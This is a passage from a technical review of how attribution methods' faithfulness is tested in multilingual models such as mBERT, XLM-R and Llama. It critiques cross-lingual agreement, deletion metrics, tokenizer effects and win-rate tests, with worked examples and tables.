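The test assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, a premise that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind much earlier work. Under this premise, a method that explains similar decisions on similar inputs differently is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the premise more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs. They add that the premise is hard to apply to text, which has no equivalent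 of slightly brightening every pixel of an image. Translation offers a way around this because it changes the words but keeps the meaning.

### From two sets of scores to one number

In Zaman and Belinkov's example, the English sentence contains "8pm" and the German one "20 Uhr". A word aligner, a program that links words to their translations, links "8pm" to both German words. The test then adds the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compares the sum with the score of "8pm".

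Suppose the full sentences are "The train leaves at 8pm" and "Der Zug fährt um 20 Uhr", and that "20" scores 0.18 and "Uhr" 0.20. With invented scores for the other words, the comparison looks like this:

| | The | train | leaves | at | 8pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English scores | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| German scores, aligned | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well the two rows agree, using only the ranks of the words. If $n$ is the number of words and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of word $i$, then without ties

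$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Only "leaves" and "at" swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The value of $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Zaman and Belinkov average $\rho$ over all sentences and languages and call the result cross-lingual faithfulness. "Agreement" is a more cautious name, because the result measures faithfulness only if the premise holds.

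Their task was natural language inference, in which a classifier predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained mBERT and XLM-R on 433,000 English sentence pairs, three times each with different random seeds, and tested them on XNLI, which has the same sentence pairs in 15 languages. The main results cover Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, which were among the languages on which both models performed best.

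### Results by method

The table shows agreement for attributions of the model's top prediction. Methods that score each embedding dimension separately have two results, one for the norm and one for the mean.

| Method | $L_2$ norm | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Embedding values alone | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Saliency (absolute gradient) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
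| Guided backpropagation | 0.57 | 0.00 |

| Method with one score per word | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.23 |
| Leave one word out | 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.04 |

For input times gradient, the choice between norm and mean matters more than the choice between most methods. The last two rows of the first table isolate this effect. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at a component called ReLU, which these models replace with a smoother function, so here it gives the ordinary gradient. With the same model and sentences, averaging the absolute values of that gradient gives an agreement of 0.57, and averaging the signed values gives 0.00.

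The norm discards the sign, so a word like "not" would count as agreement even if it strongly supported the prediction in English and strongly opposed it in German. An agreement of 0.72 means that the same words have large scores in both languages, but not that they push the prediction in the same direction. The norm also breaks the completeness of integrated gradients. The mean preserves completeness up to a constant factor, but its agreement is only 0.19.

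The result for embedding values alone is the strongest evidence against the test. This method, which Zaman and Belinkov call activation, uses only the numbers in each word's embedding, not the model's output. It would give the same scores whether the model predicted "implies" or "contradicts", so it cannot explain the decision. Yet with the norm it scores 0.70, more than integrated gradients and almost as much as the highest-scoring method. Zaman and Belinkov treat activation like any other method, and they recommend input times gradient with the norm as the most faithful. But that method multiplies the gradient by the same embedding values, and adding the gradient improves agreement by only about 0.02.

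The reason embeddings agree so well across translations is uncertain. Very common words such as "the" and "der" may have embeddings of similar size, and names, numbers and punctuation marks are often the same tokens in both languages. Either would produce agreement even if the model reached its decisions differently in each language.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret, especially for LIME and Shapley sampling. Zaman and Belinkov fitted LIME to 50 altered versions of each input and averaged Shapley values over 25 samples. With so few samples, two LIME runs on the same English input might disagree too. Without repeated runs on the same input, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from translation. Sampling noise doesn't explain all of it, because leaving out one word at a time involves no sampling and still reaches only 0.15. Agreement also varies by model. Shapley sampling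 scored 0.37 on mBERT and 0.08 on XLM-R.

Zaman and Belinkov also computed attributions for the loss, which measures the model's error relative to the correct label. This raised agreement from 0.19 to 0.24 for averaged integrated gradients and from 0.23 to 0.27 for Shapley sampling. One possible reason is that the loss uses the same label in both languages, while the top predictions may differ. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using either correct labels or human rationales in faithfulness tests.

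Deletion tests on the English sentences separated the methods much less. Comprehensiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.32, and its standard deviation across methods was 0.01, compared with 0.25 for cross-lingual agreement. Zaman and Belinkov infer that noise from the broken sentences hides real differences. They may be right, but a wide spread is an advantage only if differences in faithfulness cause it. Much of the spread in cross-lingual agreement comes from the choice between a norm and a mean. The embedding-only method didn't stand out on comprehensiveness either, scoring 0.31 with the norm. It did rank last on sufficiency, at 0.32, where lower is better.

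### Results by language

Zaman and Belinkov repeated the experiment with Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the three languages on which the models did worst. The second and third columns below give their averages over both models, and the last two average their separate results for mBERT and XLM-R.

| Language | Task accuracy | All methods | Input times gradient, norm | Embedding values alone, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
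| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| French | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Bulgarian | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Thai | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Urdu | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Swahili | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Across these languages, average agreement correlates strongly with accuracy (r = 0.83, p = 0.02). Zaman and Belinkov conclude that attributions are less faithful in languages that the models represent poorly. But the correlation uses only seven languages, taken from the two ends of the accuracy range. It excludes the seven in between, including Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be over the whole range.

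Thai does not fit the pattern. It has the highest accuracy of the bottom three languages but by far the lowest agreement. The contrast is clearer in the results for individual models. XLM-R classified 71.4% of the Thai pairs correctly, and mBERT 71.2% of the German pairs, but agreement with input times gradient and the norm was 0.27 for Thai and 0.71 for German. These are different models, but poor performance on the task can hardly explain the gap.

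The embedding-only method (last column) keeps about 30% of its European agreement in Thai and about 75% in Swahili and Urdu. The average over all methods keeps 36% in Thai, 70% in Swahili and 65% in Urdu. Most of the decline thus appears even in a method that explains nothing about the model's decision, so the decline alone is not evidence that attributions become less faithful. Other possible causes include errors in matching words between translations, the lack of spaces between Thai words, and differences in how the models embed each language.

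For XLM-R, the agreement between saliency and the norm falls to 0.25 in Urdu, about half its European level of 0.51, while the agreement for embedding values alone stays at about 70% of its European level. Something about the gradients themselves therefore differs between English and Urdu. The cause could be noise in the gradients or a real difference in what the model uses.

### Different reasons for the same label

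A model can give the same label to two sentences for different reasons, and a faithful attribution method should then produce different scores. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in English in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, using a two-stage classifier. The first stage selects some words and the second receives only those words, so the selection shows which information the classifier used without an attribution method.

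Ju and colleagues then searched for paraphrases that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, they found a paraphrase with no overlap in selected words for 31.8% of film reviews, and with 20% replaced, for 50.5%. They counted synonyms as identical, so a change of vocabulary alone doesn't explain the lack of overlap. Unlike ordinary translation, their search looked for the worst cases, so the figures don't show how often translation changes a model's reasons. They do show that a model's reasons can differ between texts with the same label and similar meanings.

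In Zaman and Belinkov's experiment, even the predicted labels often differed between translations. They describe no step that excludes pairs with different predictions, although the premise covers only similar outputs. mBERT's accuracy was 81% on the English inputs and 51% on the Swahili ones, so for at least 30% of the pairs it was right in English and wrong in Swahili. The same subtraction gives at least 10% for German. For these pairs, attributions for the top prediction explain two different decisions, so there is no reason for them to agree.

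Excluding them would help, but requiring the same label is a weak check when the task has only three labels. Ju and colleagues suggest also excluding low-confidence predictions and testing on models that are more robust to small changes in wording.

Zaman and Belinkov checked whether their models represent translations similarly. They compared the internal representations of batches of eight English inputs with those of the translations of those inputs and of random batches in the other language. The multilingual models matched the right translations more often than single-language models did. This shows that a translation resembles the original more than unrelated text does, a much weaker claim than the premise. A Turkish BERT also did better at matching translations than an English BERT trained on the task, which Zaman and Belinkov say needs further investigation.

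### Errors in word alignment

Wrong links between words lower the agreement even if the model and the attribution method work perfectly. In the train example, suppose the aligner links "train" to *um* and "at" to *Zug*. The aligned scores of "train" and "at" become 0.14 and 0.32, and the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Missing links also matter because Zaman and Belinkov's formula, as written, gives an English word with no counterpart an empty sum, which is zero. For methods without negative scores, this puts the word at the bottom of the ranking.

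To test the role of alignment, Zaman and Belinkov replaced the aligner's links with random ones for one of their mBERT models, and the correlations fell to nearly zero. They take this as evidence that alignment is essential to the method. A poor aligner would also pull the correlations towards zero, and they found correlations closer to zero in Thai, Swahili and Urdu. They did not measure how accurate the aligner's links were in those languages.

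Their aligner, awesome-align, compares a multilingual model's representations of the words, so it probably works worst for the languages the model represents least well. Ebrahimi, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Meeting the Needs of Low-Resource Languages*, tested it on four Indigenous languages of the Americas paired with Spanish. With an unadapted mBERT, the alignment error rate was 60% for Shipibo-Konibo, 63% for Guarani, 67% for Quechua and 70% for Bribri. Further training on translated sentences reduced the average from 65% to 48%, compared with 51% for FastAlign, an older statistical program.

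These figures probably overstate the problem for Thai, Swahili and Urdu, because mBERT was not trained on the four languages, while Zaman and Belinkov used a version of the aligner with additional multilingual training. But for a language like Bribri, spoken by about 7,000 people, the test would mostly measure how well the aligner works. Aligning a few hundred sentences by hand would make the test far more informative, but it would require speakers with time to do the work.

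### An earlier test without fixed word links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multi-Lingual Pre-trained Language Models Reveal Consistent Token Attributions in Different Languages?*, used integrated gradients and softer word matching. Their measure spreads each word's attribution over the words of the translation, weighting each match by the similarity of the two words' embeddings in a space shared by the languages. A sentence compared with itself scores 1. On XNLI, mBERT scored 0.33 for English and Spanish, 0.21 for English and Thai, and 0.19 for English and Arabic. Wang and colleagues conclude that multilingual models give different attributions to words with the same meaning.

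The conclusion doesn't follow from the scores, because imperfect embeddings also lower them. Suppose a sentence has two words with attributions of 0.7 and 0.3, and their translations have the same attributions. If each word has a similarity of 0.4 to its own translation and 0 to the other word's translation, the score is $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, which is below 0.5 even though the attributions agree perfectly.

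Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the score depends mostly on the embeddings. On XNLI, five models of different types and sizes gave nearly the same score for any given language, for example between 0.194 and 0.206 for Arabic. On a paraphrase task, training XLM-R on Korean instead of English raised its accuracy on Korean from 73% to 81%, but the English–Korean score only went from 0.262 to 0.263. One would expect a measure of how the model uses words to change more.

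Like Zaman and Belinkov, they found that languages with higher agreement had higher accuracy. The five non-English languages that both studies tested on XNLI also rank in the same order: Spanish, French, German, Bulgarian, Thai. These results may not amount to a replication, because both measures depend on matching words between English and the other language. If matching works better for languages that resemble English, and the models also perform better on those languages, both studies would find this order regardless of the quality of the attributions.

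### Generative models

Later studies of generative models find both similarities and differences between languages, but they compare units larger than words, so they don't directly check the results for mBERT and XLM-R. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compared attention in closely matched Chinese and English prompts about causes and effects. Attention to parts of the sentence followed similar trends through the model's layers, and subjects received more attention than verbs in both languages. The study attributes these similarities partly to the close match between the prompts. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) found that LLaMA models encode the question and retrieve the answer in separate phases, a pattern that appears in the attributions for all the tested languages. Averages like these can be similar across languages even when the scores for individual sentences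 differ.

Attribution to a whole document does not require a word aligner, because the scores of its tokens can be added together. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) did this for English questions that required two documents, sometimes in different languages. The study concludes that models attend to the first document when it is in another language but struggle to extract the right intermediate answer from it. A high attribution score therefore shows that a document influenced the output, but the model may still have failed to understand it.

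Another way to avoid alignment is to keep the input fixed. *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) had models, including Llama 3 8B, translate the same English sentences into several languages and compared the attention on the English words. In its examples, the attention patterns were close for similar target languages and clearly different for others. Because the outputs differ, the explanations don't have to match under the premise of these tests, so the differences aren't evidence that attention is unfaithful.

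*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) similarly compares the reasoning that models write out. It assesses separately whether translated prompts lead to the same answer and whether the written steps are comparable, and it calibrates the comparison of steps across language pairs. Zaman and Belinkov's measure includes neither the separate assessment nor the calibration. Basu and Chakraborty, who include a control with translated data in their deletion tests, also decline to rank languages. They report that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and deletion method.

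## Tests that remove words from multilingual and single-language classifiers

A test can also compare two models on the same text, rather than one model on translations of it. For example, a model trained on 100 languages and one trained only on French can classify the same French reviews. If attributions are less faithful for the multilingual model, people who need explanations have a reason to prefer a single-language model where one exists.

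Zhao and Aletras made this comparison in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. For each language they chose three tasks, such as sentiment, topic classification and natural language inference, and trained four classifiers on each task: mBERT, a single-language BERT, XLM-R and a single-language RoBERTa. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and XLM-R is the multilingual version of RoBERTa. Each multilingual model has a similar architecture to its single-language counterpart, so the two differ mainly in tokenizer, vocabulary and training text. Their accuracy differs by at most about 3 percentage points.

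The study tested five attribution methods: attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, which here was a row of zeros. The study tested no perturbation-based methods, so the results don't cover LIME or SHAP.

### What the scores measure

Zhao and Aletras rescale the two standard deletion measures using $m(0)$, the model's confidence for an input of zeros. As long as no deletion raises the confidence, their formulas for a text $x$ and a rationale $r$ simplify to

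$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x) - m(x \setminus r)}{m(x) - m(0)} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(r) - m(0)}{m(x) - m(0)}$$

Higher scores are better on both measures. Zhao and Aletras average each measure over rationales of 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens, or 1, 5 and 10% for long texts, and divide the result by the score of a random baseline. For a single text and rationale length, the denominators cancel, so a comprehensiveness of 1.5 means deleting the rationale lowers the confidence 1.5 times as much as deleting random tokens. A score of 1 means the attribution does no better than chance.

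This ratio also depends on how much random deletions lower the model's confidence. Suppose the confidence can fall by at most 0.4. If random deletions lower it by 0.1, a perfect rationale can score 4, but if they lower it by 0.3, the same rationale can score only 1.33. Equally good attributions can therefore get lower scores in a model that is more sensitive to random deletions. Zhao and Aletras publish only the ratios, so their results don't show how much of a gap between two models' scores comes from this sensitivity.

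### Opposite results for the two multilingual models

The table gives each multilingual model's score minus that of its single-language counterpart, averaged over tasks and attribution methods. An asterisk marks a gap with a p-value below 0.05.

| Language | mBERT, sufficiency | mBERT, comprehensiveness | XLM-R, sufficiency | XLM-R, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.078 | +0.079 | −0.143 | −0.378* |
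| Chinese | +0.036 | +0.129 | −0.005 | −0.157* |
| Spanish | +0.123* | +0.168* | −0.153 | −0.121 |
| French | +0.083 | +0.202* | −0.193* | −0.455* |
| Hindi | +0.039 | −0.080 | −0.009 | −0.018 |
| Mean | +0.072* | +0.100* | −0.100* | −0.226* |

Attributions for XLM-R mostly score below those for single-language RoBERTa, while attributions for mBERT mostly score above those for single-language BERT. The largest gap is in French, where comprehensiveness is 1.055 for XLM-R and 1.510 for French RoBERTa. Lower accuracy can't explain this gap, because XLM-R was more accurate than French RoBERTa (85.1% against 82.2%). Zaman and Belinkov, by contrast, found higher agreement between translations where the models were more accurate.

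The averages hide large differences between tasks. Averaging the five attribution methods separately for each French dataset gives these comprehensiveness scores:

| French task | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1.14 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.03 |
| Natural language inference | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| Paraphrase | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.11 |

Sentiment accounts for about three quarters of the gap between XLM-R and French RoBERTa, and for all of mBERT's advantage over French BERT. In Spanish, mBERT's advantage also comes from sentiment, where the gap is +0.51, compared with almost zero on the other two tasks. However, mBERT scores lower than BERT on English film reviews, also a sentiment task (1.27 against 1.43). On inference and paraphrase, the rationales of BERT and mBERT score barely higher than random tokens, so these tasks can't show which model's attributions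 are more faithful.

Integrated gradients is the only method with significant gaps on both measures in both pairs of models, but the gaps have opposite signs in the two pairs. Its comprehensiveness is 0.154 higher for mBERT than for single-language BERT and 0.265 lower for XLM-R than for single-language RoBERTa. Being multilingual therefore doesn't have a consistent effect, even for a single attribution method.

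Zhao and Aletras also trained each classifier three times but computed attributions only for the most accurate copy, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between copies. Some of the smaller gaps may fall within that variation.

### Soft deletion

The gaps almost disappear with a gentler form of deletion. The standard measures are "hard" because they remove or keep whole tokens. They also ignore the order of tokens within a rationale, so two attributions that select "like" and "movie" get the same score whichever word they rank first. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed "soft" versions that remove part of every token in proportion to its attribution score. If token $i$ has the embedding $x_i$ and the score $a_i$, the model receives

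$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i$$

where $e_i$ is a random list of ones and zeros and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For soft comprehensiveness, each entry of $e_i$ is 0 with probability $a_i$, so important tokens lose the most. In an embedding of 768 numbers, a token with a score of 0.5 loses about 384 of them, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 77. For soft sufficiency, each entry is 1 with probability $a_i$, so important tokens keep the most. Neither version requires anyone to choose a rationale length.

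To test these measures, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one rated a real attribution as more faithful than random scores, assuming that the real attribution usually is. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and hard comprehensiveness in 39.4%. For sufficiency, the soft version did so in 46.2% of cases and the hard version in 34.9%. Only soft comprehensiveness exceeded the 50% expected from choosing at random, although ties count against a measure here and may have lowered all four figures. All four datasets in this test were English.

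In the multilingual comparison, the mean gap in soft comprehensiveness was +0.002 for mBERT and −0.011 for XLM-R. The mean gap in soft sufficiency was −0.001 for mBERT and +0.015 for XLM-R. Zhao and Aletras conclude that there is no discrepancy in faithfulness when the metrics use the whole distribution of scores.

Another possibility is that soft comprehensiveness is too insensitive to detect a gap, in which case similar scores for two models don't show that their attributions are equally faithful. In English, all 60 combinations of model, task and method have soft scores between 1.17 and 1.22, while their hard scores range from 0.92 to 3.21. On Chinese reviews, attention in mBERT has a hard score of 2.16 and a soft score of 1.00.

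This may be because the perturbation is small. If the attribution scores of a 30-token sentence add up to 1, as attention weights do, they average about 0.03. Soft comprehensiveness then removes only about 3% of the embedding values, which may be too little to affect the prediction much. Soft sufficiency varies more between models, but not in a consistent direction.

### Model size

Zhao and Aletras first considered whether model size could explain the opposite results. XLM-R has at least 2.2 times as many parameters as most of the single-language RoBERTa models, while mBERT has about 1.5 times as many as most of the BERT models. If size is the cause, a larger XLM-R should fall further behind, so they repeated the experiment with XLM-R large, which has 550 million parameters instead of 278 million.

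The mean sufficiency gap grew from −0.100 to −0.186, and the English gap from −0.143 to −0.300. Zhao and Aletras conclude that the larger the multilingual model, the less faithful its rationales are compared with those of a single-language model.

Comprehensiveness doesn't support this conclusion, because its mean gap was −0.226 for the smaller XLM-R and −0.197 for XLM-R large. One score visibly affects the average for XLM-R large. On an English reading task, integrated gradients scored 3.28 with this model, while the other four methods scored between 0.61 and 0.83. If integrated gradients had scored 0.7, the mean gap would have been about −0.23, almost the same as for the smaller model.

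The Hindi results also contradict the size explanation. The Hindi RoBERTa is the smallest model in the comparison, with 83 million parameters, so XLM-R is larger than it by the greatest factor. Yet Hindi has the smallest comprehensiveness gap of the five languages, and its sufficiency gap is close to zero.

"Larger" is also ambiguous here. The smaller XLM-R has 250,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each, which take up 192 million of its 278 million parameters. In the English RoBERTa, embeddings take up only about 38 million of 125 million. The rest of the network has about 86 million parameters in both models, so almost all of the difference in size comes from the vocabulary. XLM-R large has twice as many layers as the smaller XLM-R, and longer embeddings. The first comparison therefore tests a larger vocabulary and the second a deeper network, and it isn't clear that the two should affect attributions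 in the same way.

Zhao and Aletras also compared two sizes of English BERT. The larger model had lower average scores in most cases (for attention, a comprehensiveness of 1.564 against 1.699), but integrated gradients scored slightly higher on both measures with the larger model. Size may well matter, but this result applies equally to English and doesn't explain why mBERT usually scores higher than its smaller counterparts.

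### Fertility and the correlation of −0.91

Zhao and Aletras then examined tokenizers. Multilingual models usually split words into more pieces than single-language models do, and this alone can change attribution scores. The table shows each multilingual model's fertility (the average number of tokens per word) minus that of its single-language counterpart, alongside the gap in comprehensiveness.

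| Comparison | Fertility gap | Comprehensiveness gap |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 0.064 | +0.079 |
| mBERT, Spanish | 0.086 | +0.168 |
| mBERT, French | 0.005 | +0.202 |
| XLM-R large, English | 0.195 | −0.250 |
| XLM-R large, Spanish | 0.119 | −0.099 |
| XLM-R large, French | 0.186 | −0.434 |

The two columns have a correlation of −0.91, and Zhao and Aletras infer that heavier splitting might lower faithfulness. Both the preprint and the published version contain errors in reporting these figures. The table swaps the labels of the BERT and RoBERTa pairs, and one sentence links a fertility gap above 0.1 to *more* faithful attributions for multilingual models. The detailed figures and the appendix correctly show less faithful attributions. The text also names the smaller XLM-R as the source of the gaps, but the numbers are for XLM-R large. Using the smaller model's gaps would change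 the correlation only to −0.94.

The main problem is that the correlation rests on six points in two clusters. All three XLM-R comparisons have a larger fertility gap than any mBERT comparison, so any other difference between the two pairs of models, such as their training text, could produce the same correlation. The French mBERT result is especially hard to reconcile with the splitting explanation. mBERT and French BERT split French words almost equally, so splitting should produce almost no gap in comprehensiveness, but mBERT's lead is the largest of the five languages.

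Results for individual datasets weaken the explanation further. On Spanish sentiment, mBERT's fertility is 0.166 higher than Spanish BERT's, and XLM-R's is 0.140 higher than Spanish RoBERTa's. Despite these similar amounts of extra splitting, mBERT's comprehensiveness is 0.51 higher than Spanish BERT's, while XLM-R's is 0.37 lower than Spanish RoBERTa's. Across all 18 comparisons on individual English, Spanish and French datasets, using the smaller XLM-R, the correlation is only about −0.29.

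Zhao and Aletras left Hindi out of this analysis because they saw no substantial gap in faithfulness there. But Hindi is a useful test because it has the largest fertility gaps in the study. The Hindi RoBERTa splits a word into 3.67 tokens on average, and XLM-R into 1.52. If splitting strongly reduced faithfulness, attributions for XLM-R should score well above those for Hindi RoBERTa, but they score about the same. Adding the two Hindi comparisons to the six points changes the correlation from −0.91 to −0.14. The Hindi RoBERTa is an extreme case that strongly affects the new correlation, so −0.14 isn't a good estimate of the true relationship either. But the change shows that the original result depends on which languages are included. Tokenization alone also did not explain Basu and Chakraborty's results for generative models.

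### Giving XLM-R a French tokenizer

A correlation can't separate the tokenizer's effect from that of the rest of the model, so Zhao and Aletras also changed the tokenizer directly. They chose French and the RoBERTa pair because the gap was largest there.

Researchers replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with that of French RoBERTa. Many French tokens were already in XLM-R's vocabulary and kept their embeddings. Each missing token received a weighted average of the embeddings of similar tokens that both vocabularies contain. The layers above the embeddings came from XLM-R unchanged. The resulting model splits words as French RoBERTa does but otherwise starts from XLM-R's parameters. Its scores should therefore resemble French RoBERTa's if the tokenizer causes the gap between the two models' scores, and XLM-R's if the layers do.

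They also tested an English RoBERTa with the same French tokenizer. They derived its new embeddings from English tokens with similar meanings, which they identified using bilingual word embeddings. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over the three French tasks.

| Model | Attention | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 1.087 | 1.035 | 1.069 | 1.001 |
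| XLM-R with French tokenizer | 1.394 | 1.266 | 1.435 | 1.353 |
| English RoBERTa with French tokenizer | 1.305 | 1.321 | 1.474 | 1.309 |
| French RoBERTa | 1.573 | 1.267 | 1.667 | 1.476 |

The new tokenizer closed 63% of the gap between XLM-R and French RoBERTa for attention, and practically all of it for input times gradient. Sufficiency also rose for every method, though for DeepLift it rose only from 1.013 to 1.032, compared with 1.201 for French RoBERTa. Zhao and Aletras conclude that the discrepancies in faithfulness come primarily from differences in tokenization, not in how the models process meaning.

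This is the study's strongest evidence that tokenizers matter, but it doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. The metric counts tokens, so a new tokenizer can change the score even if the model relies on the same word and the attribution correctly identifies it. Suppose a ten-word review contains one decisive word, and deleting any part of it lowers the confidence by 0.4. One tokenizer keeps every word whole, while another splits the decisive word into three pieces. A 10% rationale is one token in both cases, and the attribution correctly picks the decisive word or one of its pieces.

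| | Decisive word kept whole | Decisive word in three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the review | 10 | 12 |
| Drop after deleting the rationale | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a random token hits the word | 1 in 10 | 3 in 12 |
| Average drop after deleting a random token | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Comprehensiveness relative to random | 10 | 4 |

The score falls from 10 to 4 only because a random token is more likely to belong to the decisive word when that word is split into more pieces. The tokenizer swap moved some words from the second column to the first, which would look like a large gain in faithfulness.

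It is unclear whether this effect is large enough to explain the French results. XLM-R produces 1.53 tokens per French word and French RoBERTa produces 1.35, a small difference of about 31 versus 27 tokens for a 20-word text. But XLM-R splits 32% of French words, while French RoBERTa splits 21%. If the extra splits mostly affect long, informative words, the random baseline could change more than expected from the token counts.

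The swap also changed the model's embeddings, and Zhao and Aletras don't report the accuracy of the two adapted models, so it isn't clear whether the adapted models perform the French tasks as well as the originals. Choosing the pair with the largest gap also makes it more likely that chance contributed to that gap. If it did, some of the gap would have disappeared after any retraining.

A test based on whole words could distinguish these possibilities. It would combine token scores into word scores, delete the same number of words for each model, and compare the results with deleting random words. If XLM-R still scored much lower with its own tokenizer than with the French one, the cause would be the model or its attributions. If the gap disappeared, the cause would probably be the token-based metric. A useful second check would be to put XLM-R's tokenizer into French RoBERTa, whose scores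 should then fall. Zhao and Aletras report neither test.

### Languages outside the comparison

None of the five languages is clearly low-resource. Zhao and Aletras suggest studying low-resource languages in future work, and warn that their results may not apply to languages outside the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families, such as Swahili and Turkish. Hindi comes closest to being low-resource because its single-language models were trained on a small amount of text, but it shows no significant gap for either multilingual model.

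This design is hard to extend to more languages because it needs a single-language model for each, and few languages have one. Zhao and Aletras add that newer generative models, such as Llama and Gemma, are multilingual by default, so they have no obvious single-language counterparts. If a language has no single-language model, a deletion test can still compare an attribution with random tokens in the multilingual model, but it can't show whether a single-language model would have given more faithful explanations.

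## Tests against randomly chosen words in generative models

In their ICE preprint of March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty compared attributions with randomly chosen tokens in seven generative models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. This test does not need a single-language counterpart. GPT-2 dates from 2019, LFM2 from 2025, and the other five models from 2023 and 2024.

They computed attributions from gradients and from attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. They used sentiment data in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, and data for four English tasks. The multilingual comparison includes neither integrated gradients nor a perturbation-based method, so it provides no evidence about SHAP or LIME.

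### How a win rate works

For each rationale, Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random token sets of the same size and count how many the rationale beats. In the toy sentence "The film was not good", a 20% rationale is one word. Removing "not" lowers the model's confidence by 0.7, removing "good" lowers it by 0.3, and removing any other word changes nothing. Suppose the 50 random draws pick each word ten times.

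| Rationale | Beats | Ties with | Loses to | Win rate, ties count half | Win rate, ties count as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 40 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| "good" | 30 | 10 | 10 | 70% | 60% |
| "the", "film" or "was" | 0 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 0% |

A rationale picked at random would average 50% in the fifth column but only 28% in the last. A 50% win rate therefore indicates chance performance only if ties count as half a win or almost never occur. Ties should be rare in a real model, because a 30-token text has almost 600,000 sets of six tokens, and two sets rarely give exactly the same confidence.

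The win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so Basu and Chakraborty add an effect size, which is the number of standard deviations between the rationale and the average random set. On e-SNLI, the English inference task, gradients in Llama 3.1 win 97.2% of comparisons with an effect size of 2.50. Attention in Llama 3.2 wins fewer comparisons, 86.4%, but has a larger effect size of 3.77.

They call an attribution faithful above 60%, weakly faithful from 55%, near-random from 50% and "anti-faithful" below that. The "faithful" label is generous, since a rationale that earns it may do worse than almost 40% of random sets. The "anti-faithful" label is harsh for scores just below 50%. The published confidence intervals mostly extend 4 to 6 points either way, so a score of 49% is not evidence that an attribution is worse than chance.

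### Large differences between models, small ones between languages

The table shows win rates for attention when the test deletes tokens. The English column uses SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and the last row is the average over models.

| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | German | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 57.5 | 15.8 | 49.1 | 65.4 | 29.7 |
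| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 80.8 | 39.1 | 44.6 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 37.1 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 49.0 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 82.7 | 50.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 | 72.6 | 60.2 | 53.5 | 65.6 | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 | no valid output | 56.1 | 67.2 | 43.2 | 65.4 | 49.0 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 | 69.0 | 52.7 | 59.6 | 48.6 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
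| Average | 57.2 | 60.3 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 60.2 |

The average win rates for the six languages lie between 54% and 60%, some above and some below the English average of 57%. Models can differ far more within a single language, by 65 points in French and 50 in Turkish, though by only 11.5 in Chinese. The model doesn't predict the win rate well either. Llama 3.1 has the highest win rate in French and the lowest in German, where Qwen has the highest in the whole table.

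These data show no general deficit outside English, but that conclusion depends on which English dataset is used for comparison. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the same seven models average 68.8%, more than in any of the six languages. The French dataset also consists of film reviews, while the Arabic one consists of tweets and the German one of customer feedback from social media, so the columns differ in language, text type and length at once. Basu and Chakraborty ran a control with translated data, which better separates language from content, and concluded that model and language jointly determine faithfulness.

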